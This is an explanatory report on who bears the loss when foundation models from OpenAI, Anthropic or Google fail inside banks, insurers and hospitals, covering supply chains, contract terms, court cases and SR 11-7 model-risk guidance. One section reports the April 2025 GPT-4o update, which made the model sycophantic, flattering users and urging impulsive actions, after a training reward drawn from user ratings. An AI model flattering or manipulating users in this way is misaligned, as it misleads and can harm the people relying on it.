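# Who is liable when a third-party AI model fails inside a bank, insurer or hospital

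## The parties, the kinds of failure and the ways a loss is assigned

Liability for third-party AI concerns who bears the loss when an organisation relies on an AI model made by another company and the model goes wrong. The question is especially important in banking, insurance and health care, where a wrong output can lead to a refused loan or a delayed diagnosis, and where the law already places heavy duties on the institution dealing with the customer or patient. Many of these institutions buy access to large models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead of training their own. They use the models to sort insurance claims, gather evidence on suspicious payments and draft messages between patients and clinicians. Large general-purpose models that other organisations build into their own products and processes are usually called foundation models.

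### The supply chain

The model provider trains a foundation model and sells access to it. Access often comes through a cloud host, such as Microsoft, which operates the computers the model runs on. An integrator builds a product on the model and sells it to the deployer, the bank, insurer or hospital that uses the model in its own work. The customer or patient at the end of the chain usually deals with the deployer and may never learn who the other parties are. "Upstream" means nearer to the model provider, and "downstream" means nearer to the deployer and the people it serves. Some chains lack one of these parties, and some companies fill two of the roles.

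A current example in banking is the "Financial Crimes AI Agent" announced in May by FIS (2026), a financial technology company that keeps transaction and account records for thousands of financial institutions. The agent runs on Anthropic's model, Claude. When an investigator opens a possible money-laundering case, the agent is meant to collect the evidence from the bank's systems, compare the activity with known patterns and bring the riskiest cases forward, but the investigator still makes the decision. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first banks to take part, with a wider release planned for the second half of 2026. The chain runs from Anthropic to FIS to the bank to the account holder (FIS did not name a cloud host).

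Anthropic's engineers work inside FIS and help design the agent, which blurs the boundary between provider and integrator. FIS also plans agents for credit decisions, where an error would directly affect a borrower. Its chief executive, Stephanie Ferris, described the future of banking as a trusted provider "who stands between your customers and the AI making decisions about their money". The announcement does not cover the contracts that would determine whether FIS bears the loss when an agent fails.

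The insurance chain includes a publicly named cloud host. Microsoft's *Shift Technology helps hundreds of insurers fight claims fraud using Azure OpenAI* (2025) reports that the software company Shift Technology uses OpenAI's GPT models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and adopts new ones soon after their release. One of Shift's customers, AXA Switzerland, was an early adopter of its product Shift Claims. At launch, Shift Technology (2025) said the product assesses each claim, decides whether software or a person should handle it, and can process some claims from start to finish. Early adopters reported an overall automation rate of 60%. Shift did not say which model Shift Claims runs on, so a chain from OpenAI through Microsoft and Shift to AXA's policyholders is likely but not certain, and a policyholder with a rejected claim would find it even harder to trace.

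Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Tennessee, is both deployer and integrator. On 1 April 2026 its first clinic began using an assistant that asks patients follow-up questions and then drafts a fuller message to their care team. Patients can edit or discard the draft. The model comes from OpenAI through Azure. Vanderbilt built the layer around it, which pairs every question with the hospital's triage protocols and national nursing guidelines and bars the assistant from giving medical advice.

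Other hospitals buy that layer from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. In April 2023, Microsoft and Epic announced that they would build OpenAI's models into Epic's software (Microsoft, 2023). Ochsner Health in New Orleans launched GPT-4 through Epic, according to the American Medical Association article *Never terse, always on*. OpenAI (2026) also sells a version of ChatGPT directly to hospitals, including Cedars-Sinai and HCA Healthcare, and supplies companies such as Abridge and Ambience that make documentation tools for clinicians. A single hospital could easily depend on one provider through several contracts, each with different terms.

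### Model-level and deployment-level failure

A model-level failure is a fault in the foundation model itself, so it can appear at every deployer at once. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which records changes for business customers, gives a small example. OpenAI released the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work.

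Suppose an insurer had used one of those models to read photographs of damaged cars. Even if the insurer had chosen its own settings carefully, the results could have been less accurate than they should have been, as could those of every competitor using the same model. The bug may have been in the code that prepares images rather than in the trained model, but this makes little difference to the insurer because it can repair neither.

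A deployment-level failure comes from how one deployer configured, supervised or used the model. For example, Epic's software can draft replies to patients' messages for a doctor or nurse to check. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain said that a clinician who sends every draft unedited is using the feature incorrectly, and that health systems have to monitor for this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians nearly always needed to edit such drafts before sending them. If a hospital never monitors and a nurse sends a patient a draft with the wrong dose, the failure is at the deployment level, because a hospital with the same model and a working check would have caught the mistake.

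Even so, the draft was wrong before the nurse sent it. Many real losses will happen this way, with the model producing an error and the deployer letting it through. This tends to help the companies upstream, because they can point to a person downstream who had the chance to stop the error. FIS leaves the decision to the bank's investigator, and Vanderbilt has a person handle the message to the patient. Both are sensible precautions, but they also make that person likely to be blamed.

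The protection that human review gives depends partly on volume. Epic reports that its AI tool Art has helped staff at the Memorial Hermann health system write more than 55,000 messages to patients. If, hypothetically, clinicians approved one draft in a hundred without reading it, more than 550 messages would have gone out unchecked. A deployer needs to know its actual rate, and so does anyone who later has to divide the blame.

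### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a provider's change reaching all its users is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

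According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

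The flattery came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It had not announced the change in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

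Who held this evidence matters as much for liability as the speed of the release. The reward signals, the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them were all internal to OpenAI, and outsiders know about them because OpenAI chose to publish an account. A hospital or lender whose model changed in the same way would at most have noticed that the answers were different.

The case has a limit, though, because the update went to people using ChatGPT, and businesses that connect their own software to a model can often choose when it changes. OpenAI offers them "snapshots", fixed versions whose behaviour is meant to stay consistent. It also offered a moving label, chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using, though it recommended other models for most business integrations. A deployer that chose the moving label gave up control over when the model changed.

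A fixed version also lasts only until the provider retires it. For standard deployments on Azure, Microsoft lets customers move automatically to each new default version, move only when their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Customers who refuse must upgrade by hand, or their deployment stops working on the retirement date. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default, and customers can return to the earlier major version until it retires. A careful deployer can therefore gain time to test, but while it stays on a fixed version, it shares any faults in that version with everyone else using it.

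### Four questions about one loss

People often ask who is liable for an AI failure as if the question had one answer. It combines at least four questions, and the answers can point to different companies:

1. Whom does the supervisor hold accountable?
2. Whom can the injured person sue?
3. Who pays whom under the contract?
4. Who is insured?

A supervisor is a public authority that oversees institutions such as banks or insurers. It generally starts with the institution, regardless of who made the model. It examines how the institution inventories, tests, approves and monitors its models (which banks call model risk management) and how it selects, contracts with and monitors outside suppliers (third-party risk management). A supervisor may be able to order the institution to compensate customers or pay a penalty, but it often has much less power over a model provider further up the supply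 chain.

The injured person's right to sue comes from a different body of law. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed the person a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and so caused the harm. Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for injuries it causes, without proof of carelessness. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so it is unclear when this claim can be brought against a model provider. The doctrine also generally covers bodily injury and property damage rather than purely financial loss, so it suits a patient better than someone refused a loan.

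Between companies, the contract largely determines who bears a loss. A warranty is a promise about the quality or performance of what a seller supplies, and a buyer can claim for breach of it without proving carelessness. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, so an indemnity against copyright claims does not cover a bank's losses from claims that it refused loans unfairly. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. Caps and indemnities normally bind only the companies that agreed to them, so a cap in a hospital's contract with its supplier does not by itself reduce what a patient can claim from either of them.

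An insurance policy determines whether a company that has to pay for a loss can pass the cost to its insurer, within the policy's limits and exclusions. It does not settle who was at fault, so a company can be plainly responsible for a loss and uninsured against it.

These questions all involve recourse, the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover some or all of the sum from another responsible party. Supervisors and injured people tend to reach the deployer first, because it is the company they know. If the deployer has no recourse, it bears the loss even when everyone agrees that the fault began upstream. In a longer chain, parties may have to seek recourse one contract at a time. A bank would claim from its integrator and the integrator from the model provider, and a low liability cap in either contract could leave most of the loss with the party making the claim.

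### A lender with a $60 million loss

In an invented example, a lender pays a model provider $3 million a year for a foundation model and uses it to assess loan applications. A model-level fault then causes the lender to refuse loans to people who should have received them. The lender pays a total of $60 million in redress to those applicants and penalties to the authorities.

The lender buys directly from the provider, so the claim involves no integrator or cloud host. The lender's own settings did not cause the fault, but it is unclear whether better testing by the lender would have revealed it. The loss equals twenty years of fees, which matters when a contract ties its liability cap to what the customer has paid. A contract or an insurance policy may cover the redress that compensates applicants but exclude the penalty, because the penalty punishes the lender for its own breach of the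 rules.

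## What the model providers' contracts promise

If the lender with the $60 million loss bought its model on a provider's standard terms, it could probably recover no more than $3 million from the provider, and perhaps nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish terms for business customers. OpenAI's customers can accept its terms by clicking a button, accepting an order form or using the service. The three providers' terms protect customers fairly well against copyright claims but promise very little about the accuracy of the model's answers. A large bank or hospital may negotiate better terms, starting from the published ones.

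The providers revise these terms, so the dates matter. OpenAI published one version of its Services Agreement on 1 May 2025. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. Both versions have the same exceptions to the liability cap (ConductAtlas, *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). OpenAI's separate *Service terms* (2026), dated 13 November 2026, override the agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* was still dated 17 June 2025 in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* (2026).

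### Indemnities for intellectual property

The providers' most generous promise concerns intellectual property. Anthropic will defend a customer and pay the judgment if someone claims in a lawsuit that the customer's paid use of Claude, or an output from that use, violated an intellectual property right. This includes claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property rights, and its *Service terms* add claims about outputs for customers who connect their own software to its models or use an enterprise version of ChatGPT. Google Cloud gives two indemnities, one for its use of training data and one for generated output.

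If a bank's model reproduces a newspaper article in a note to clients and the newspaper sues, the provider would probably take over the bank's defense. But if a borrower sues over a wrongly refused loan, the bank defends the case alone.

Even the copyright promise has conditions. OpenAI does not cover an output if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its citation, filtering or safety features, or should have known the output was likely to infringe. Both companies exclude trademark claims over outputs used in trade.

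The most important exclusion for a bank or hospital covers combining the model with other products. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service or outputs with technology it did not supply. OpenAI's exclusion for outputs is broader, because its indemnity does not apply at all if the customer used the output in combination with another company's products. Nearly every serious deployment combines the model with something else, such as a loan system or a patient record. The wording would allow a provider to invoke the exclusion in such cases, though it might choose not to with a good customer.

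Microsoft and Amazon attach similar conditions, according to State of AI, an adviser's website. Microsoft covers outputs from its Azure OpenAI service if the customer uses the safeguards and content filters Microsoft requires, and Amazon covers outputs from selected models on its Bedrock service if the customer uses Amazon's safety features. The website wrongly reports that Anthropic publishes no indemnity, so a buyer should check these details against the contracts. The details matter to institutions such as Vanderbilt, which gets OpenAI's model through Azure and so may depend on Microsoft's promise instead of OpenAI's.

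### Promises about accuracy

Anthropic sells its service "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". The customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and where a person should review it, and must warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

OpenAI promises slightly more, warranting in the May 2025 agreement that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation" when customers use them as the agreement requires. But the agreement disclaims any guarantee that content will be accurate or that OpenAI will correct defects. In a version of its agreement published by Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, Google gives no general warranty and makes no representation about content in its services.

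The protection OpenAI's warranty gives depends on what OpenAI promises in its documentation. An insurer affected by the image-encoding bug of September 2026 could argue that a model documented as able to read images had failed to do so in a material respect, though OpenAI could reply that the model still read them, only less well. The lender's case is harder, because technical documentation is unlikely to cover who deserves a loan.

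A warranty can also limit what the customer recovers if the provider breaches it. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* include a one-year warranty for certain installed software, called Premium Software. If the software fails to match its documentation, Google repairs it, replaces it or refunds prepaid fees, and the customer can claim nothing else for the breach. Under a similar term, the lender would recover some of its $3 million in fees but none of its $60 million loss.

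Providers have a reasonable case for these disclaimers. A provider sells the same model to a novelist and a mortgage lender, often at the same price, and cannot easily foresee what each will do with it. The lender knows its own use, can test the model on past applications and can have a person review the model's output before it affects an applicant. This is a good argument for disclaiming liability for deployment-level failures, but a weaker one for model-level failures. For example, no customer could have bargained over the risk in the GPT-4o update, because only OpenAI had access to the warning signs.

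### Limits on medical, credit and insurance uses

OpenAI's *Service terms* describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In the section on ChatGPT for Healthcare, which is sold to hospitals, OpenAI tells clinicians to verify the product's output and not to rely "primarily or solely" on it when making decisions about a patient. It also tells them not to use the product on medical images or heart traces.

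A hospital that wants to put patient data through OpenAI's services must also sign OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum. The November 2024 version requires the customer to test the services for accuracy in its own uses and to let only trained, properly licensed people use them for health care work. That work includes billing and claims processing, so the requirement applies to health insurers too. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for any diagnosis, course of treatment or claims activity.

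OpenAI warns in its terms for ChatGPT for Financial Services that data and outputs may be inaccurate or out of date. The customer is responsible for its own decisions, for what OpenAI's agents do on its behalf, and for supervising those agents as closely as the task requires. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about credit, insurance or medicine without human review.

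These limits could badly weaken the lender's claim. If the lender let the model reject applicants automatically, it may have broken the usage policies, which the May 2025 agreement requires customers to follow. OpenAI's warranty covers only use that complies with the agreement, so the lender could lose the warranty, which was the only promise it had. It would also have to indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims related to the misuse. If OpenAI sued over the breach, the agreement's bar on claims for indirect losses would no longer protect the lender.

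According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), Google extended its limits to AI agents in October 2026, prohibiting customers from using them for "high-risk activities". A hospital would have to check whether Google's definition of that term covers its own use.

### The cap and the excluded losses

Both Anthropic and OpenAI cap their liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. State of AI reports that this is also typical for Google's and Microsoft's AI products, but it misstates Anthropic's cap as six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap applies whether the customer sues for breach of contract, negligence or strict product liability.

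The formula for capping liability has barely changed in years. *Contract AI Fundamentals* (2023), by the contract-rating company TermScout, found that in April 2023 both OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business capped liability at twelve months' fees. OpenAI allowed no exceptions then, but by May 2025 it exempted gross negligence or wilful misconduct, either side's indemnities, and the customer's duty to pay its bills.

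Anthropic's contract exempts only the indemnities from the liability cap. Even if a customer could prove that Anthropic had been grossly negligent, the cap would still apply under the contract, and the customer would have to argue that the law overrides it.

Both companies also exclude indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits. Lawyers usually distinguish these from direct losses, which follow naturally from a breach, but parties often dispute the boundary. The lender would argue that paying redress to wrongly refused applicants is the natural result of a faulty lending model. The provider would argue that the redress comes from the lender's own dealings with other people and from rules that apply to lenders. If the provider won, the lender would recover none of the redress, whatever the cap.

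OpenAI's May 2025 agreement exempts some breaches from this exclusion but still applies the cap to them. If OpenAI broke its security commitments and applicants' data leaked, the lender could claim for indirect losses too. But it would still get no more than a year's fees unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Providers promise customers much less protection for unfinished products. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for them and set a separate limit on liability. Google limits its liability for pre-release products to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. If the lender had been using a Google preview model, $25,000 would have covered about 0.04% of its loss.

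### The customer's indemnity to the provider

The customer also makes promises to the provider, which can be expensive. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must defend OpenAI and cover its costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's application or content. "Content" includes the model's outputs as well as the customer's inputs.

If one of the refused applicants sues OpenAI directly, arguing that the model discriminated, OpenAI could require the lender to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, even though the fault began in the model. The lender's indemnity has no stated exception for OpenAI's own mistakes. The liability cap does not apply to it either, so the lender could owe OpenAI more than the $3 million it is claiming from OpenAI. The lender could contest this, because courts often want clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

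Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs or to certain kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic could try to read "related to" very broadly, since every output responds to some input. However, the indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. A careless mistake in training might not fall under any of these exceptions.

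IAPP's *Contracting Around AI* warns that AI vendors may require such indemnities, and makers of health software have used comparable hold-harmless clauses.

### What the lender would recover

The lender first has to show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty. Anthropic's terms include no promise about performance, and OpenAI promises only that its service will perform as its documentation describes. Without a breach of contract, the lender could sue for negligence, but many courts do not let a company recover purely financial losses that way from a business it has a contract with. If no claim succeeds, the provider owes nothing, whatever the liability cap.

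Suppose the lender does prove a breach and persuades the arbitrator that its losses are direct. The cap then decides the result:

| Term in the contract | Most the lender can recover | Share of the $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' fees, when the fault comes three months after signing | $0.75 million | 1.25% |
| Twelve months' fees, after a full year | $3 million | 5% |
| Three times annual fees | $9 million | 15% |
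| Five times annual fees | $15 million | 25% |
| Separate $25 million cap for claims by loan applicants | $25 million | 42% |

A fault soon after signing is especially bad for the lender, because the cap counts only fees already paid. The cap also rises more slowly than the risk when a lender expands its use of the model quickly. If it moves from a small trial to all of its applications in one month, it takes on the full risk at once, while its cap is still based on the trial's fees.

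The cap would have to be twenty times the lender's annual fees to cover its whole loss. Under the first four terms, it would probably make no difference whether the provider also had to pay the lender's regulatory penalties. If the penalties were $15 million, the remaining $45 million of redress would already exceed each of those caps.

The same figures show why a provider resists higher caps. If a hundred lenders of this size used the model and each lost $60 million, they would lose $6 billion in total. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the provider would owe them at most $300 million. Without a cap, it might not survive, and the lenders would then recover only part of what it owed them. A provider that had to cover such losses in full would probably charge far more than $3 million a year. But a cap leaves the rest of the loss with the lenders, who may be no better prepared for it.

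### How common these terms are

Legal commentary often cites three figures on AI contracts: 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, 33% indemnify customers against intellectual property claims and 17% warrant that their product will match its documentation. The figures come from TermScout's data, and CodeX, Stanford Law School's centre for legal technology, published them in March 2025 in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. That analysis, by CodeX affiliate Olga Mack, compares AI contracts with contracts for software sold by subscription.

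AI vendors were only slightly more likely than ordinary software vendors to cap their own liability (88% against 81%), but much less likely to offer warranties (17% against 42%). They were also less likely to promise to comply with all applicable laws (17% against 36%) and to cap what the customer might owe them (38% against 44%).

The weak point is the sample, which Mack describes as "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors" without giving its size or explaining how she chose the contracts. TermScout's wider database holds thousands of agreements, but the AI sample could be tiny. Every percentage she reports for AI vendors would fit a sample of only 24 contracts, in which 17% would mean four contracts. The sample may have been larger, but the uncertainty is a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points.

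The sample probably also includes many smaller companies that build on other companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer intellectual property indemnities, while two-thirds of the sampled vendors did not. The figures are therefore a better guide to the terms a hospital might get from a start-up integrator than to those of the largest model providers.

TermScout's method suits the figures on caps and warranties fairly well. TermScout's *Contract Clause Database* (2026) lists the questions its reviewers answer about each contract, including what the caps are, which exceptions apply and what kinds of damages each side gives up. TermScout does not yet count AI-specific clauses, such as those on a model's transparency, in its ratings. Its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that market practice is still too unsettled to provide a benchmark.

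Later writers have made the 88% figure sound worse than it was. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) repeated it and added that vendors often limit damages to monthly subscription fees. That claim is not in Mack's article, and it contradicts the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. State of AI then cited Loring and Sevener as saying that 88% of vendors cap liability at monthly or annual fees, and calculated how little protection a monthly cap would give. A lender that used that calculation would underestimate its likely cap by a factor of twelve.

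### What large customers negotiate

Banks and hospitals rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so most of the evidence comes from lawyers' advice and data on ordinary software contracts. Common Paper, a company that provides standard contracts, found in 2026 that 96% of subscription software agreements set the general liability cap at one year's fees. Higher caps for particular risks were uncommon, and among those, twice the fees was overtaking five times as the usual figure. With a cap of twice its fees, the lender would recover at most $6 million, or 10% of its loss.

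OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum is a published example of a higher cap. It limits OpenAI's liability under the addendum to $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees, whichever is greater. The cap would be $1 million for a clinic that pays $50,000 a year, which is twenty times its fees, and $9 million for a hospital that pays $3 million a year.

The higher figure is less useful for a clinical error than it looks, because it applies only to liability under the addendum, where OpenAI's main promises concern the handling of patient data. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for diagnosis and treatment in the same document. A hospital could therefore be in a much better position after a leak of patient records than after the model gave a nurse the wrong dose.

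Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) recommends a similar division. The law firm would keep ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with correction as the first remedy, and set separate or higher caps for specific risks such as confidentiality and intellectual property infringement. In its example, a vendor that builds a financial model is responsible for building it to specification, while the customer is responsible for decisions based on bad data it supplied and for decisions made without the required approval.

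That division works well when a specification exists. With a foundation model, the lender would have to write one, perhaps by agreeing with the provider on a maximum rate of wrongful refusals when the model is tested on a set of past applicants. An arbitrator could then test whether the provider had kept its promise. Such a promise might be worth more to this lender than a higher liability cap, because the lender recovers nothing without a breach.

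Loring and Sevener advise customers to ask for an indemnity against discrimination and bias claims caused by the tool. Both providers' current terms exclude indemnities from the liability cap, so this clause could cover much of the lender's redress. Their advice is not evidence that the large model providers agree to such an indemnity.

Rights to information may be easier to obtain. An article in the National Law Review recommends that vendors keep the logs and records needed for compliance and cooperate with audits and regulatory inquiries. These records could also help the lender prove that a fault in the model caused its loss, which it could hardly do from its own files. If a vendor cannot explain how its system reaches its outputs, the article suggests asking for a stronger indemnity or a higher liability cap.

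### The integrator's gap

An integrator signs one contract with the deployer and another with the model provider, and the liability caps in the two may not match. Suppose an integrator charges a bank $10 million a year for a lending product and pays the model provider $1 million a year for the model inside it. The bank negotiated a cap of twice its annual fees, or $20 million, but the integrator accepted the provider's standard cap of one year's fees, or $1 million.

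The model then fails and the bank loses $60 million. The bank claims the maximum of $20 million from the integrator, which can recover at most $1 million from the provider. The bank is left with $40 million of the loss, the integrator with $19 million and the provider with $1 million, even if everyone agrees that the model caused the loss. If the integrator is a small company without $19 million, the bank bears more of the loss.

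The integrator may also have guaranteed the bank a certain level of accuracy to win the sale. If the provider guaranteed none, the integrator could owe the bank $20 million and have no claim against the provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the integrator would have to indemnify OpenAI if loan applicants sued OpenAI over the integrator's application.

The provider's copyright indemnity might not cover a bank that buys from an integrator, either. Anthropic's indemnity covers its customer and that customer's personnel, successors and assigns. The bank is none of these, so it needs a separate promise from the integrator.

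Providers are more careful about passing duties down the chain. OpenAI's Healthcare Addendum requires an integrator to tell its customers about the limitations of the outputs they receive, and to ensure that those customers let only qualified people use the outputs. (OpenAI calls them "Upstream Customers", although they are further down the supply chain.) A hospital could therefore owe duties that came from a contract it never signed, without gaining any right to claim against OpenAI.

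Venable's *Considerations for Handling AI Licensing and Related Data in Tech Contracts* advises vendors to check their agreements for the underlying AI before they offer a tool to customers. An integrator that follows this advice will probably try to promise the bank no more than the provider has promised it. The integrator then avoids owing the bank more than it can recover from the provider, and the bank bears any loss those promises don't cover. To protect itself, the bank can ask to see the provider's terms and require the integrator to get the bank's approval before changing models.

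### When a court sets a cap aside

Courts usually enforce a liability cap that two businesses have agreed to. Jeff Andrews, a technology lawyer quoted in Bracewell's *AI Buyer Beware*, expects the established principles to apply to AI contracts unless there is a pressing public policy reason against it. The lender is a sophisticated buyer that could have read the terms, so a court is unlikely to have much sympathy for it.

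The main exceptions to the liability limits are fraud, deliberate harm, gross negligence and cases where a statute forbids the limit. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the section also bars clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. But the court left companies free to limit what they owe for a simple breach of contract.

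Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts in the excepted countries. European product liability law also forbids a company to use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, though this would not help a lender with a financial loss.

Gross negligence is the exception a customer is most likely to invoke after a model-level failure. It generally means an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a mistake that a careful company might also make is not enough. The GPT-4o update would be a difficult case because OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts but had also run its usual evaluations and acted within days. The case would be much stronger against a provider that released a lending model without testing it on any loan applications.

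*Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike* tests the same argument on ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

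Delta sued in Georgia that October and accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, among other claims. CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to turn a contract dispute into something larger. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass and a narrower fraud claim proceed. She noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer.

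At that stage the judge decided only that Delta's allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not find CrowdStrike grossly negligent or remove the cap. The decision lets Delta seek internal evidence about how CrowdStrike tested the update, and gives CrowdStrike a reason to settle for more than the contract provides.

A customer of an AI provider would find Delta's approach harder to follow. A crashed computer is obvious, and one trial run might have revealed the fault. A model that refuses 3% more applicants than it should could pass thousands of individual checks before anyone noticed the pattern. The provider could also cite many evaluations it had run, even if none measured what went wrong.

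The customer may also be unable to go to court, because both OpenAI and Anthropic require binding arbitration. Arbitration is normally private and often gives the parties less access to each other's documents. If an arbitrator set aside a model provider's liability cap, other banks and hospitals might never hear of it.

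## United States bank guidance from SR 11-7 to the 2026 changes

A bank must answer to its supervisor for the whole of a model's failure, even if it recovers a twentieth of its loss from the model provider. Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share oversight of state-chartered banks with the states. For fifteen years, SR 11-7 was the main federal guidance on how banks should test their models. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI, such as the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

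### What SR 11-7 expected

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. (SR stands for "Supervision and Regulation", a series of Federal Reserve letters.) Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress. According to the American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, too few people inside the banks had independently challenged those models.

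The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be judgments as long as the output was a number. A credit scorecard was clearly a model, and a foundation model that estimated an applicant's chance of default almost certainly was too. A foundation model that only summarised the loan file was harder to classify.

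The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who had a reason to look for a model's faults, the expertise to find them and enough standing to get the model changed. The expert testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had the expertise but lacked that standing.

Validation had three parts. The bank first examined the model's conceptual soundness by reviewing its design, its assumptions and the evidence behind them. It then monitored the model in use, partly by comparing it with other models. Finally, it compared the model's predictions with what happened, a step called outcomes analysis.

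The agencies applied the same expectations to models that banks bought as to those they built. A bank was supposed to require evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, test results, and a clear account of the model's limitations. It also had to ask what data the vendor had used and whether those data were representative of its own customers. If the vendor would not disclose its code, the bank could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. The bank also needed a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

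This compromise suited the typical product of 2011. A company selling credit scores had built them for lending and tested them on loans, so it could tell a bank a lot about them without revealing its code.

### Why a foundation model is hard to validate

Suppose the lender that lost $60 million had tried to follow SR 11-7. Its software sends a loan file to the foundation model and receives an answer over a connection called an API.

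The first difficulty is assessing conceptual soundness. Someone validating a scorecard can look at each of perhaps fifteen variables and ask why a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by forty points. A foundation model may have billions of weights, which the provider usually keeps secret. Even with access to them, the validator could not tell directly from the weights how the model treats a missed payment.

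The provider's own evidence is not much help either. The provider can supply test results, but mostly for general abilities such as coding, because it did not build the model for lending. It probably cannot show that its training data resemble data on the lender's applicants, since most of the training data are not loan records.

Sensitivity analysis is possible but much less complete for a model that reads loan files written in ordinary language. If a model had fifteen variables, the lender could learn a good deal by testing each at five levels, in 75 runs. A loan file in ordinary language has no fixed list of inputs to test. The answer might change with the order of the documents or the wording of the instructions, and the same file can produce different answers on two runs.

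Testing on past loans can overstate how well a model will perform on new ones. If the provider trained the model in 2026, the training data probably describe what happened after 2023, including which employers closed and where house prices fell. The model may therefore do well on loan applications from 2023 partly because its training data cover the years that followed. It will not have that information for new applicants.

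Live results arrive slowly because a loan can take a year or two to go bad, and by then the provider may have retired the model version that approved it. This lender's fault is even harder to find from live results, because the model wrongly rejected applicants. Those applicants never got loans, so the lender has no repayment records that would reveal the mistake.

The lender could watch its refusal rate instead. Suppose an update raised the rate from 20% to 23%. With 1,000 applications a month, the lender would need about three months of data on each version to have an 80% chance of telling the rise from random variation. It would do better to run a few thousand saved applications through both versions on the day of the change. That would quickly show that the new version refuses more people, but not which version is right. This test works only if the provider gives notice and keeps the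 old version available.

A bank can therefore test a foundation model fairly thoroughly from the outside, and a supervisor could reasonably criticise a bank that did not try. But tracing a fault to its origin in the model usually requires evidence that only the provider has.

### The April 2026 replacement

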